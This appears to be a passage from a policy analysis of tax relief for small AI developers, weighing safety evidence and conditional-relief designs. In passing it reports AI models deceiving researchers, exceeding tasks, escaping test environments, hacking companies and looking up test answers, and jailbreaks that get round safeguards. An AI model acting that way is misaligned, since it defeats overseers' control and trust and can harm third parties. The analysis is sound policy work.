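None of the nine companies is as small as entrant B. The institute chose companies mainly by how well their models ranked on a public leaderboard, so a start-up with a modest model had no chance of being graded. The index therefore compares incumbents with well-funded challengers and provides almost no evidence about the companies that would use an exemption.

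With only nine companies, we also can't separate the effect of being small from the effects of being outside the United States or releasing model weights. The five companies that have published a safety framework, a document explaining how they will manage severe risks, are all American or belong to an American company. The other four are Chinese or French. Voluntary pledges are common among American developers, while Chinese companies respond more to binding rules and official standards, and the institute gave its reviewers a guide to Chinese regulation so that they could allow for this. DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral also release models whose weights anyone can download.

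The five companies that answered the survey also have the five highest scores. Answering was one of the 37 indicators and gave reviewers more evidence to reward, though careful companies may also be more willing to answer. Another indicator was support for a 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence. The institute had organised that call, so a company could lose marks for disagreeing with the institute's politics.

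The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it cannot easily tell a company with poor practices from one that publishes little. This probably biases the index against small developers, because writing and updating a framework takes about as much work for a small developer as for a large one. B might test its models well and still get a low grade because nobody had time to write up the tests. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) adds that the scores do not certify how safely individual models perform in production.

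A published framework can also make a company look safer than it is. Reviewers judged xAI's thresholds "effectively non-binding" because the company had not settled who would make decisions about them. They gave its framework a D, barely above the D- given to Alibaba and Z.ai, which had not published one. Meta's written whistleblower policy was reasonable, but reviewers marked the company down for enforcing an agreement that stopped someone from criticising it.

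The most worrying finding for tax relief is that the leading developers, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, have all weakened earlier pledges to pause development if their models became too dangerous. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) describes this as a voluntary system eroding before governments have replaced it. Some of the new pledges depend on what competitors do, so a careless entrant could give incumbent A a written excuse to take less care. If A's 100 units each became 1 percent more harmful, the extra $1 million of harm would equal the harm from one additional unit from B.

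### Tests and disclosure

The index's grades for current harms come closest to measuring results, because they draw on models' performance in safety tests and on serious incidents involving a company's products. Z.ai and Alibaba each got a C- in this area, ahead of Meta's D- and xAI's F. Anthropic still came first and Mistral still failed. One reviewer called even this part of the index "not a fully representative assessment of current harm", since benchmarks miss problems such as chatbots that encourage self-harm.

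Researchers at Stanford and other universities graded a wider range of companies in the 2025 *Foundation Model Transparency Index*, which measures how much developers disclose about their models. IBM scored 95 out of 100, while xAI and Midjourney, a small company that makes an image generator, tied for last with 14. Writer and AI21 Labs, two fairly small companies that sell models to businesses, scored higher than Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Business customers may demand more information than the public does, so a developer's customers could affect its disclosure more than its size does. Disclosure is only loosely connected with catastrophic risk, though.

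Resistance to misuse is more relevant. The clearest comparison comes from a 2025 test in which the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) gave models overtly malicious requests combined with a common jailbreak, a trick for getting around a model's safeguards. The most secure model from DeepSeek, a newcomer, complied with 94 percent of the requests, while the American models tested complied with 8 percent.

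That is a difference of about 12 to 1 in willingness to help, but harm also depends on how useful the help is. If the American models' answers were 12 times as useful to an attacker, the American and Chinese models would cause about the same expected harm per request. No one has tested how the answers compare in usefulness. CAISI also compared a Chinese company with American ones at a time when the US government was eager to promote American AI, and the companies on both sides have released much newer models since.

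### What the companies did

Individual decisions offer a different kind of evidence, because they show what a company was willing to give up. Moonshot, a Chinese start-up founded in 2023, released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026 and planned to let anyone download it. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company first removed material related to cyberattacks from the model's training. According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), Moonshot measured the effect by giving the model the source code of software such as the Linux kernel, a short hint about a recently disclosed flaw, and three attempts to take control of the program.

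A version trained with the material solved 90.5 percent of these tasks, and the released version solved 81 percent. The previous model, Kimi K3, had solved 33.3 percent. Moonshot's precaution therefore prevented only about a sixth of the increase in hacking ability. It did put Moonshot behind DeepSeek, whose model scored 85.7 percent on the same test. But few customers choose a model for its ability to break into computers, so Moonshot probably lost little revenue.

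OpenAI gave up more when it cancelled a launch planned for October. In September 2026 it confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that the model had tried to deceive researchers during testing and had gone beyond its assigned tasks.

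A large developer can shelve a model more easily than a small one. OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra and two other models the same month, so it could keep selling them while it worked on the problem, and it released a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. A company with only one model and two months of cash left might have had to close if it shelved that model. The case is good evidence that an incumbent can take costly precautions, but OpenAI's leaders could also have gone ahead, since the company's safety framework lets them overrule its safety advisers.

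Anthropic has the highest grade in the index, but reviewers from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, still found its safety case weak. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined the company's claim that its models posed a low risk of catastrophe through misalignment, in which models pursue goals their developers did not intend. Their best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were still limited. They gave little credit to Anthropic's safeguards or training, and they were not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk.

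The review relied only on Anthropic's internal risk report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review's publication but removed nothing from it. METR had much more access for its next assessment, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR again agreed that catastrophic risk had been low in July, but thought Anthropic's models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research.

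In November 2026 a public statement also called Anthropic unsafe. The index's reviewers had made more specific criticisms in July. Several thought that Anthropic and OpenAI were racing to build AI that improves itself, at the risk of permanently losing control of it. One judged that Anthropic's retreat from its pause pledge had undermined safety frameworks across the industry.

Accidents during testing are also hard to compare across companies. The Next Web (2026) reports that models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta escaped from test environments in the summer of 2026 and hacked real companies. Kimi K3, a start-up's model, also escaped from one, but only to look up the test answers. On these facts, it did less damage than the incumbents' models. But anyone could already download Kimi K3 without effective guardrails, whereas the American models were unreleased or had their safeguards lowered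 for testing.

Large developers may also look less safe because they search harder for incidents. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that a first search of about 141,000 transcripts found three cases in which the company's models had broken into outside systems. Anthropic then found a fourth case among transcripts it had missed, and a wider search of about 481 million transcripts found nothing else as serious. A start-up with ten employees might never notice such an incident. A government that graded developers on reported accidents would reward those that didn't look for them.

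### How far behind the followers are

A less careful developer does less damage if its models are far behind the leaders'. The best data on this gap cover open-weight models. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how long they took to match earlier scores by closed models. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry's analysis for the research group Epoch AI, covers only hacking and related skills. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) uses METR's data on the length of the tasks models can complete. The Decoder reports an earlier estimate of the gap by the UK's AI Security Institute.

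| Source | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka | General ability of Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open-weight model | 93 days |
| Raschka | General ability of Amazon's Ergo, the best American one | 177 days |
| Barry | Cyber ability of Z.ai's GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
| Mozilla | Length of tasks completed | About 4.4 months |
| UK AI Security Institute | Performance of open models | 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 in early 2025 |

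The lag has little to do with company size. Amazon is much larger than Moonshot and was nearly three months further behind. Barry's figure also predates the release of Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose hacking ability rose sharply, so the current lag in cyber ability may be shorter. However, all these comparisons leave out models the leading companies have built but not released, such as GPT-6.1 Astra.

Three months can make a large difference to the harm from misuse. Suppose a new hacking ability lets criminals do $5 million of damage a day until software companies fix the flaws it exploits, which takes 150 days from the release of the first closed model with that ability. The closed model refuses to help criminals, so they wait for an open one. If it arrives after 93 days, they have 57 days to do $285 million of damage, whereas if it arrives after 177 days, they do none. Organisations often take longer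 than this to update their software, so even a lag of six months would probably leave some of them exposed.

The same reasoning suggests that most followers add less harm than the first one. Once criminals can download Kimi K3.1 Pro, an equally capable model released 84 days later gives them almost nothing new. An entrant whose capabilities fell between those of the leaders and the best open model, as B's investors hoped, would be much more dangerous than one behind the open model. This fits the earlier suggestion to tax models by how close they are to the leader, but for misuse the best freely available model may be the better benchmark.

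Moonshot appears to apply a similar rule to itself. According to Maier, the company does not want open weights to extend the limit of what AI can do in hacking, and says that K3.1 Pro remains behind closed models that have been public for at least three months. The weakness of this rule is that if the closed models' safeguards have kept an ability from criminals, an open model that catches up makes it available to them.

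British and American government evaluators had the earlier Kimi K3 and other models carry out a long simulated attack on a company's network. TechInformed reports that Kimi K3 got to step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for the previous best open-weight model and 28.5 for the leading American models. The evaluators concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended business systems by itself if someone directed it and gave it initial access to the network. A model far behind the leaders can therefore still be dangerous to a local hospital or a town council.

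Followers may also stay behind because they learn from the leaders. The Decoder notes that a White House adviser accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable model to improve Kimi K3. A follower that keeps up this way is unlikely to reach a new and dangerous ability first, but it could still put pressure on the leader. Mozilla found that the best open model was only three index points behind the closed leader at 60 percent of the price, close enough to take many ordinary customers.

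### Small firms in other industries

Other industries have far better data on harm per unit. In Sweden, small combustion plants emitted about 70 percent more nitrogen oxides per unit of energy than larger ones in 2007. If AI entrants did 70 percent more harm per unit than incumbents and the displacement ratio was 0.8, ten new units would add $9 million of harm. However, the Swedish figures compare averages, and small plants may burn different fuels.

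Judson Boomhower's *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (2019) examines whether small companies take less care because they can go bankrupt. It uses a Texas rule that required oil and gas producers to insure against environmental damage. Producers had to comply at different times, for reasons that had little to do with their safety, so Boomhower could compare those already under the rule with those still waiting. About 6 percent of producers left the industry immediately. Most of them were small, and they tended to have poor environmental records. Of the producers that stayed, the smallest 80 percent cut their oil production by about 4 percent on average, and damage such as groundwater contamination fell sharply.

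This is the best evidence here for the judgment-proof problem, because the rule changed what companies stood to lose without making them larger. It also suggests that the danger comes from a minority of small firms. Most small producers could buy insurance and keep operating, and a tax that treated them all as reckless would have driven out many that were not.

Large firms may be responsible for some of the harm that small firms do. Al Ringleb and Steven Wiggins, in *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-Term Hazards* (1990), compared American industries by how much they exposed workers to carcinogens. They estimated that attempts to escape liability had increased the number of small corporations by about 20 percent between 1967 and 1980, as large companies left dangerous work to small ones with few assets to lose. A large AI developer could similarly avoid tax on its riskiest experiments by paying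 an exempt start-up to run them.

Some trucking companies close and register again under another name to escape their safety history. In 2012 the US Government Accountability Office looked for them by comparing new applicants for trucking licences with the records of existing companies. Of the applicants that showed signs of this, 18 percent later had a severe crash, compared with 6 percent of other new applicants. The gap is large, though the figures do not adjust for how many miles each company drove. Tax relief for any newly registered AI developer would encourage existing developers to re-register in the same way.

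The evidence from airlines is more encouraging. In *New Entrants and Safety* (1989), Adib Kanafani and Theodore Keeler compared new and established carriers after the United States deregulated air travel in 1978. They found no sign that the new carriers were less safe, though many people had expected them to save money on safety. Fatal crashes are so rare that the study could have missed a real difference. New airlines had to satisfy federal inspectors before carrying passengers, whereas new trucking companies could start driving and have their safety audit months later. In most places, an AI start-up can release a model without a prior inspection or a later audit.

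## Tying relief to safety conditions

A government can charge new entrants less while still requiring the same evidence from them. In US drug regulation, for example, a small company can avoid the fee for its first application, but regulators still review the drug as they would any other company's.

### How small drug companies avoid a fee

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) charges $4,600,753 in fiscal 2027 to review an application that requires clinical data, and half as much for one that doesn't, according to the FDA's *Prescription Drug User Fee Amendments*. To qualify for a waiver, a company must have fewer than 500 employees and be submitting its first application, according to the FDA's *I own a small pharmaceutical business*. The law firm WSGR adds that the company can't already have an approved drug on the market.

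Employees of affiliates count towards the limit. The FDA treats two companies as affiliates if one has the power to control the other, or if a third party has the power to control both. A small company would therefore have to count the employees of a large company that owned only 49 percent of it but could direct it. Part-time and agency staff count too, so a company can't get under the limit by hiring through a contractor.

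Waivers are fairly rare. The FDA's *Financial Report to Congress Prescription Drug User Fee Amendments FY 2025* counts 24 for small businesses in fiscal 2023, 15 in 2024 and 10 in 2025, when companies paid for 68 applications. (An application without clinical data counts as half.) The full fee in 2025 was about $4.3 million, so the 10 waivers cost about $43 million, or 3 percent of the $1.48 billion the FDA aimed to collect in fees. Other companies in effect make up the difference, because the FDA sets its fees to reach a revenue target.

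The FDA's waiver covers only the first application, so a company can't keep it by staying small. An exemption for AI developers below 10 units would give entrant B a reason every year to stay below that threshold. The FDA also raises 80 percent of its fee revenue target from annual fees on drugs it has already approved, which mostly spares companies with nothing to sell yet. An AI regulator could do the same by charging for models in use rather than for applications.

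The waiver probably does little to create competition, since the company still has to pay for clinical trials, which usually cost far more than the fee. A policy that also made safety tests cheaper would help an AI developer more.

### Ways to attach conditions

Relief for AI developers could depend on several kinds of evidence:

| Design | What is checked | Who checks | Cost to an entrant |
|---|---|---|---|
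| Exemption earned on a benchmark | The model's score on a standard safety test | A public or licensed tester | The test, and the work needed to pass |
| Credit for safety research | Spending records and descriptions of the work | The tax office | Whatever the credit doesn't cover, plus record-keeping |
| Credit for buying certified AI | The product's safety certificate | A certifier | Getting certified |
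| Shared public testing | The model itself | Government evaluators | Staff time and waiting |
| Compute grant with conditions | Security, test results and release plans | The agency that awards the grant | Security measures, and less freedom to publish |
| Insurance or a bond | Whether the developer could pay for harm | An insurer, or the agency holding the deposit | Premiums, or cash it can't use |

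Faivre and Cen list benchmark-based exemptions among the options for harms other than lost jobs and the local effects of data centres. A full exemption seems too generous. If careful training cuts the harm from each unit from $1 million to $400,000, the right tax is $400,000, but an exemption would reduce it to zero. A pass mark also creates a notch, because a developer whose model just misses it owes the full tax. A rate that falls gradually as the score improves would avoid both problems.

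Developers could cheat by training their models on the test questions, or by submitting one version and releasing another. They could also retake the test until they pass. If a dangerous model has a 10 percent chance of passing by luck, a developer that submits five slightly different versions has a 41 percent chance of passing at least once, assuming the attempts are independent. The tester would need to keep the questions secret, limit the number of attempts and test the released model again.

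*Tax Levers for a Safer AI Future* (Arbel, 2025) proposes a tax credit for safety research, which would reward spending rather than results. With a 30 percent credit, B would still pay $1.4 million of every $2 million it spent on safety, while a large company that relabelled $50 million of ordinary research as safety work would gain $15 million. Safety research is hard to separate from ordinary research, since teaching a model to follow instructions reliably can make it both safer and more useful. Arbel suggests that the US tax authority draw on its experience with research credits, require detailed records and compare claims with industry benchmarks.

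Arbel would also take tax benefits back from companies whose AI endangers the public. This threat would be weak against a start-up that had already spent the money. The government could hold back part of the credit until the model passed a test, but the start-up would then have to finance the work for longer.

Arbel's other credit would go to customers who buy certified AI, like a tax break for buying an efficient appliance. It might help B win cautious customers, but the cost of certification would favour A, the incumbent. If B had revenue of $50 million a year and A had $10 billion, a $1 million certificate would cost B 2 percent of its revenue and A 0.01 percent.

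Shared testing is more promising because it can reduce the total cost as well as shift it. Suppose a good set of tests for dangerous abilities costs $20 million to develop and $200,000 to run on each model. If 40 entrants each developed their own tests and ran them on one model, they would spend $808 million in total. A public laboratory could develop the tests once and run them on all 40 models for $28 million, or $700,000 per entrant. The $28 million is about a fifth of the $136 million left over from the tax on A and the 40 entrants after flat credits.

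Faivre and Cen likewise propose using tax revenue for shared evaluation tools and auditing, which no single company would fully fund. For fiscal 2026, Congress provided up to $10 million for CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre. Representative Jay Obernolte's draft federal AI bill would authorise $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029, according to his office's *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)*. The bill would also let CAISI charge fees to large developers and to the auditors it licenses. It would create a separate programme in which national laboratories, other agencies and companies test AI systems together.

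Public testing could still be expensive for B if B had to wait for it. If B spends $1 million a month on salaries and rent, a three-month wait costs it $3 million, more than four times its share of the laboratory's costs. A large developer can sell its older models while it waits. The laboratory would therefore need enough staff to meet a deadline, and it might give priority to developers with no product on the market.

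A compute grant gives the government more influence, because it can cut off the computing power. B might get $8 million worth of computing in four equal parts, each after a security check and a test of the model so far. But once B had received the last part, the government would have nothing left to withhold, so it should settle the terms for releasing the model before then. B could also do harmless work on the public machines and train a riskier model on rented chips. To prevent this, the conditions would have to cover everything B built, which would make a small grant hardly worth taking.

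The Obernolte bill would open NAIRR to small private companies and require everyone it funded to follow existing federal rules on research security. Those rules might help prevent model theft, but the bill's summary mentions no limit on what a company could release.

A bond is money that a developer deposits and loses if its model does harm. It addresses the judgment-proof problem but is hard on start-ups. If B pays 20 percent a year for capital and A pays 5 percent, a $50 million bond costs B $10 million a year and A $2.5 million, before any interest on the deposit. Insurance could be much cheaper. With a 1 percent yearly chance of a $50 million claim, an insurer might charge $1 million a year. The insurer would also have a reason to inspect B's safety work. But B might look for a cheap insurer that couldn't pay a large claim, so regulators would have to check the insurers as well.

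Guerreiro and colleagues count compulsory insurance among the measures that work better than damages when developers can't pay for all the harm they cause. But they note that major insurers have recently tried to exclude AI from corporate policies. If no one would insure B, an insurance requirement would in effect ban it, while A might have enough assets to qualify without a policy. No private insurer could pay for a $1 trillion catastrophe. Insurance makes most sense for accidents that cost millions or perhaps hundreds of millions of dollars.

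### Why limited release can work better than a tax

All these designs require someone to judge how dangerous a model is, and developers may disagree with the government's judgment. Guerreiro and colleagues prefer staged approval to a tax for this reason. Their analysis covers two periods: a possible trial on a limited number of users, then a decision about wide release based on the results. A larger trial is more likely to reveal the danger, but it also exposes society to more harm.

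As a simplified example, suppose a million people would each pay $100 per period to use a model. Society thinks there is a 1 in 4 chance that the model does no harm to others, and a 3 in 4 chance that each user causes $400 of harm. The expected harm is $300 per user, so society expects to lose $200 on every user it lets in before it learns whether the model is harmful.

The best trial follows in three steps:

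1. A trial with *m* users reveals the answer with probability √(*m*/100,000), which reaches certainty at 100,000 users.
2. If the model turns out to be harmless, selling it to everyone in the second period is worth $100 million. Society puts the chance of this at 1 in 4, so the answer is worth $25 million.
3. Society's expected gain from the trial is therefore $25 million × √(*m*/100,000) − $200 × *m*, which is highest at about 39,000 users.

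The government could charge a tax equal to the average harm, $300 per user, in the first period. A developer with the same beliefs as society would then choose a trial of 39,000 users, because it would lose $200 on each user and have the same chance of earning $100 million later. But an optimistic developer, who thought the model had a 1 in 2 chance of being harmless, would value the answer at $50 million and run a trial of 100,000 users.

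To get the right trial from the optimist, the government would have to charge it $500 per user. The government doesn't know which developers are optimists, though, and an optimist could pretend to be worried in order to pay $300. If the two types are equally common, the results are:

| Policy | Trial by a developer who agrees with society | Trial by an optimist | Society's average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
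| Tax of $300 per user | 39,000 | 100,000 | $6.4 million |
| Best single tax, about $433 | 14,000 | 56,000 | $7.0 million |
| Limit of 39,000 users | 39,000 | 39,000 | $7.8 million |

The limit works because it doesn't depend on what the developer believes. After the trial, the regulator allows a full release if the model proved harmless and otherwise keeps it off the market. The best tax still achieves 90 percent of the gain here, so a tax is useful even though a limit is better. Guerreiro and colleagues also show that a tax could match the limit if it took all the revenue of any developer that exceeded the limit, though such a tax is effectively a rule.

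A tax collected only after harm occurs does worse, because a developer who was 90 percent sure the model was harmless would expect to pay just $40 per user and would sell it to all million people straight away. The limit also works on judgment-proof developers, since it doesn't require them to pay anything.

These results measure the gain by society's beliefs, so if the optimist is right, a trial of 39,000 is too small and the limit delays a useful product. Guerreiro and colleagues accept that charging for actual damage works well if developers know much more than regulators, the two mostly agree, and courts can make developers pay. Catastrophic AI risk meets few of these conditions, because experts disagree sharply about it and no developer could pay for the worst outcomes.

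Some companies and regulators already use limited release. Guerreiro and colleagues point to Anthropic's Project Glasswing, which in April 2026 gave selected organisations access to the Claude Mythos model before any wider release. Anthropic decided who could take part and when to widen access, whereas a regulator makes those decisions in Guerreiro and colleagues' economic model. In 2015, Britain's financial regulator began letting firms test products on a limited number of customers, and more than 50 regulators have since adopted similar schemes.

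### What this means for relief based on size

A developer's size is weak evidence of its beliefs about AI risk. A founder who thinks the risk is a myth can start a company as easily as one who worries about it, and an exemption would let both avoid the tax. If the exemption also covered the trial, either could immediately sell the model in the example to a million people. The expected loss to society would be $200 million in the first period alone, whereas waiving a $4 million fee for the same company would cost the public only $4 million.

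Relief based on the number of users is easier to defend. A start-up with 39,000 customers is already running a trial of the right size, so restricting it further would achieve little. This reasoning holds for harms that grow with the number of users, such as fraud or bad medical advice, but not for a model that could help someone build a biological weapon, because one user might be enough. Testing for that ability in a trial with ordinary customers would be dangerous, so the regulator would need experts to test the model in a secure setting.

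A developer that publishes a model's weights can't take them back. Guerreiro and colleagues find that the regulator should simply allow or forbid an irreversible release, based on what is known at the time. A small open-weight developer could still offer its model through a website first, where it can shut off access, and publish the weights after the regulator has seen the results.

### Whether conditions bring back the fixed costs

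The main objection to tying relief to safety conditions is that meeting them is itself a fixed cost. Suppose a flat credit covers B's compliance costs, so B owes $5 million in tax on units that earn $7.5 million. If the conditions cost another $3 million, B's total rises to $8 million, which is more than the units earn, and it stays out. Guerreiro and colleagues leave fixed testing costs out of their model, but note that such costs would lead developers to abandon some algorithms without testing or releasing them.

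The government could pay for the tests. B would then enter, just as a small drug company can apply without paying the fee. But the tests would still require $3 million of work, and the public would pay for it. This is worthwhile only if the tests prevent enough harm or the extra competition is valuable enough.

Making the tests cheaper is better. With the public laboratory, testing costs $700,000 per entrant, and the short tax return for small developers costs $500,000. B could pay for both itself and still enter, because its total cost would be $6.2 million. Society would gain $1.3 million even if the tests prevented no harm. In an earlier version of their paper, Guerreiro and colleagues warn that testing and approval on a global scale would need a large public investment in computing power and expertise, so the laboratory would have to come first.

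Another reply is to base the duties on what a model can do instead of on the company's size. Suppose a quick screening costs $50,000, and only four of 40 entrants have models capable enough to need the full $3 million of checks. Screening all 40 and fully checking those four would cost $14 million, compared with $120 million for fully checking all 40. Most start-ups would pay only for the screening, while a start-up with a very dangerous model would get the same scrutiny as A. The screening could miss an ability that a developer added later, so developers would have to repeat it after major changes.

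Challenging A at the frontier would still be expensive, because a company with a model as powerful as A's would need the full checks before it had A's revenue. That is a reason to help the company pay for the checks, but not to excuse it from them, because its model could do as much damage as A's.

More competition can also make approval harder. Guerreiro and colleagues cite a model by Callander and Li in which firms know more than the regulator about a technology's effects. As competition increases, the regulator gets less reliable information from firms and becomes less likely to approve useful innovations. A public laboratory would help here too, because the regulator could test AI models itself instead of relying on developers' claims.

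The Obernolte bill does almost the reverse of the drug fee waiver. Only developers above its $500 million revenue threshold would have to hire a licensed auditor, so a smaller company would be exempt however powerful its model was. But a small developer that voluntarily had a national laboratory test its model might have to reimburse the cost, unless the Secretary of Commerce waived it. To follow the drug rule, the bill would have to require audits for every sufficiently capable model and waive the cost of a small company's first audit.
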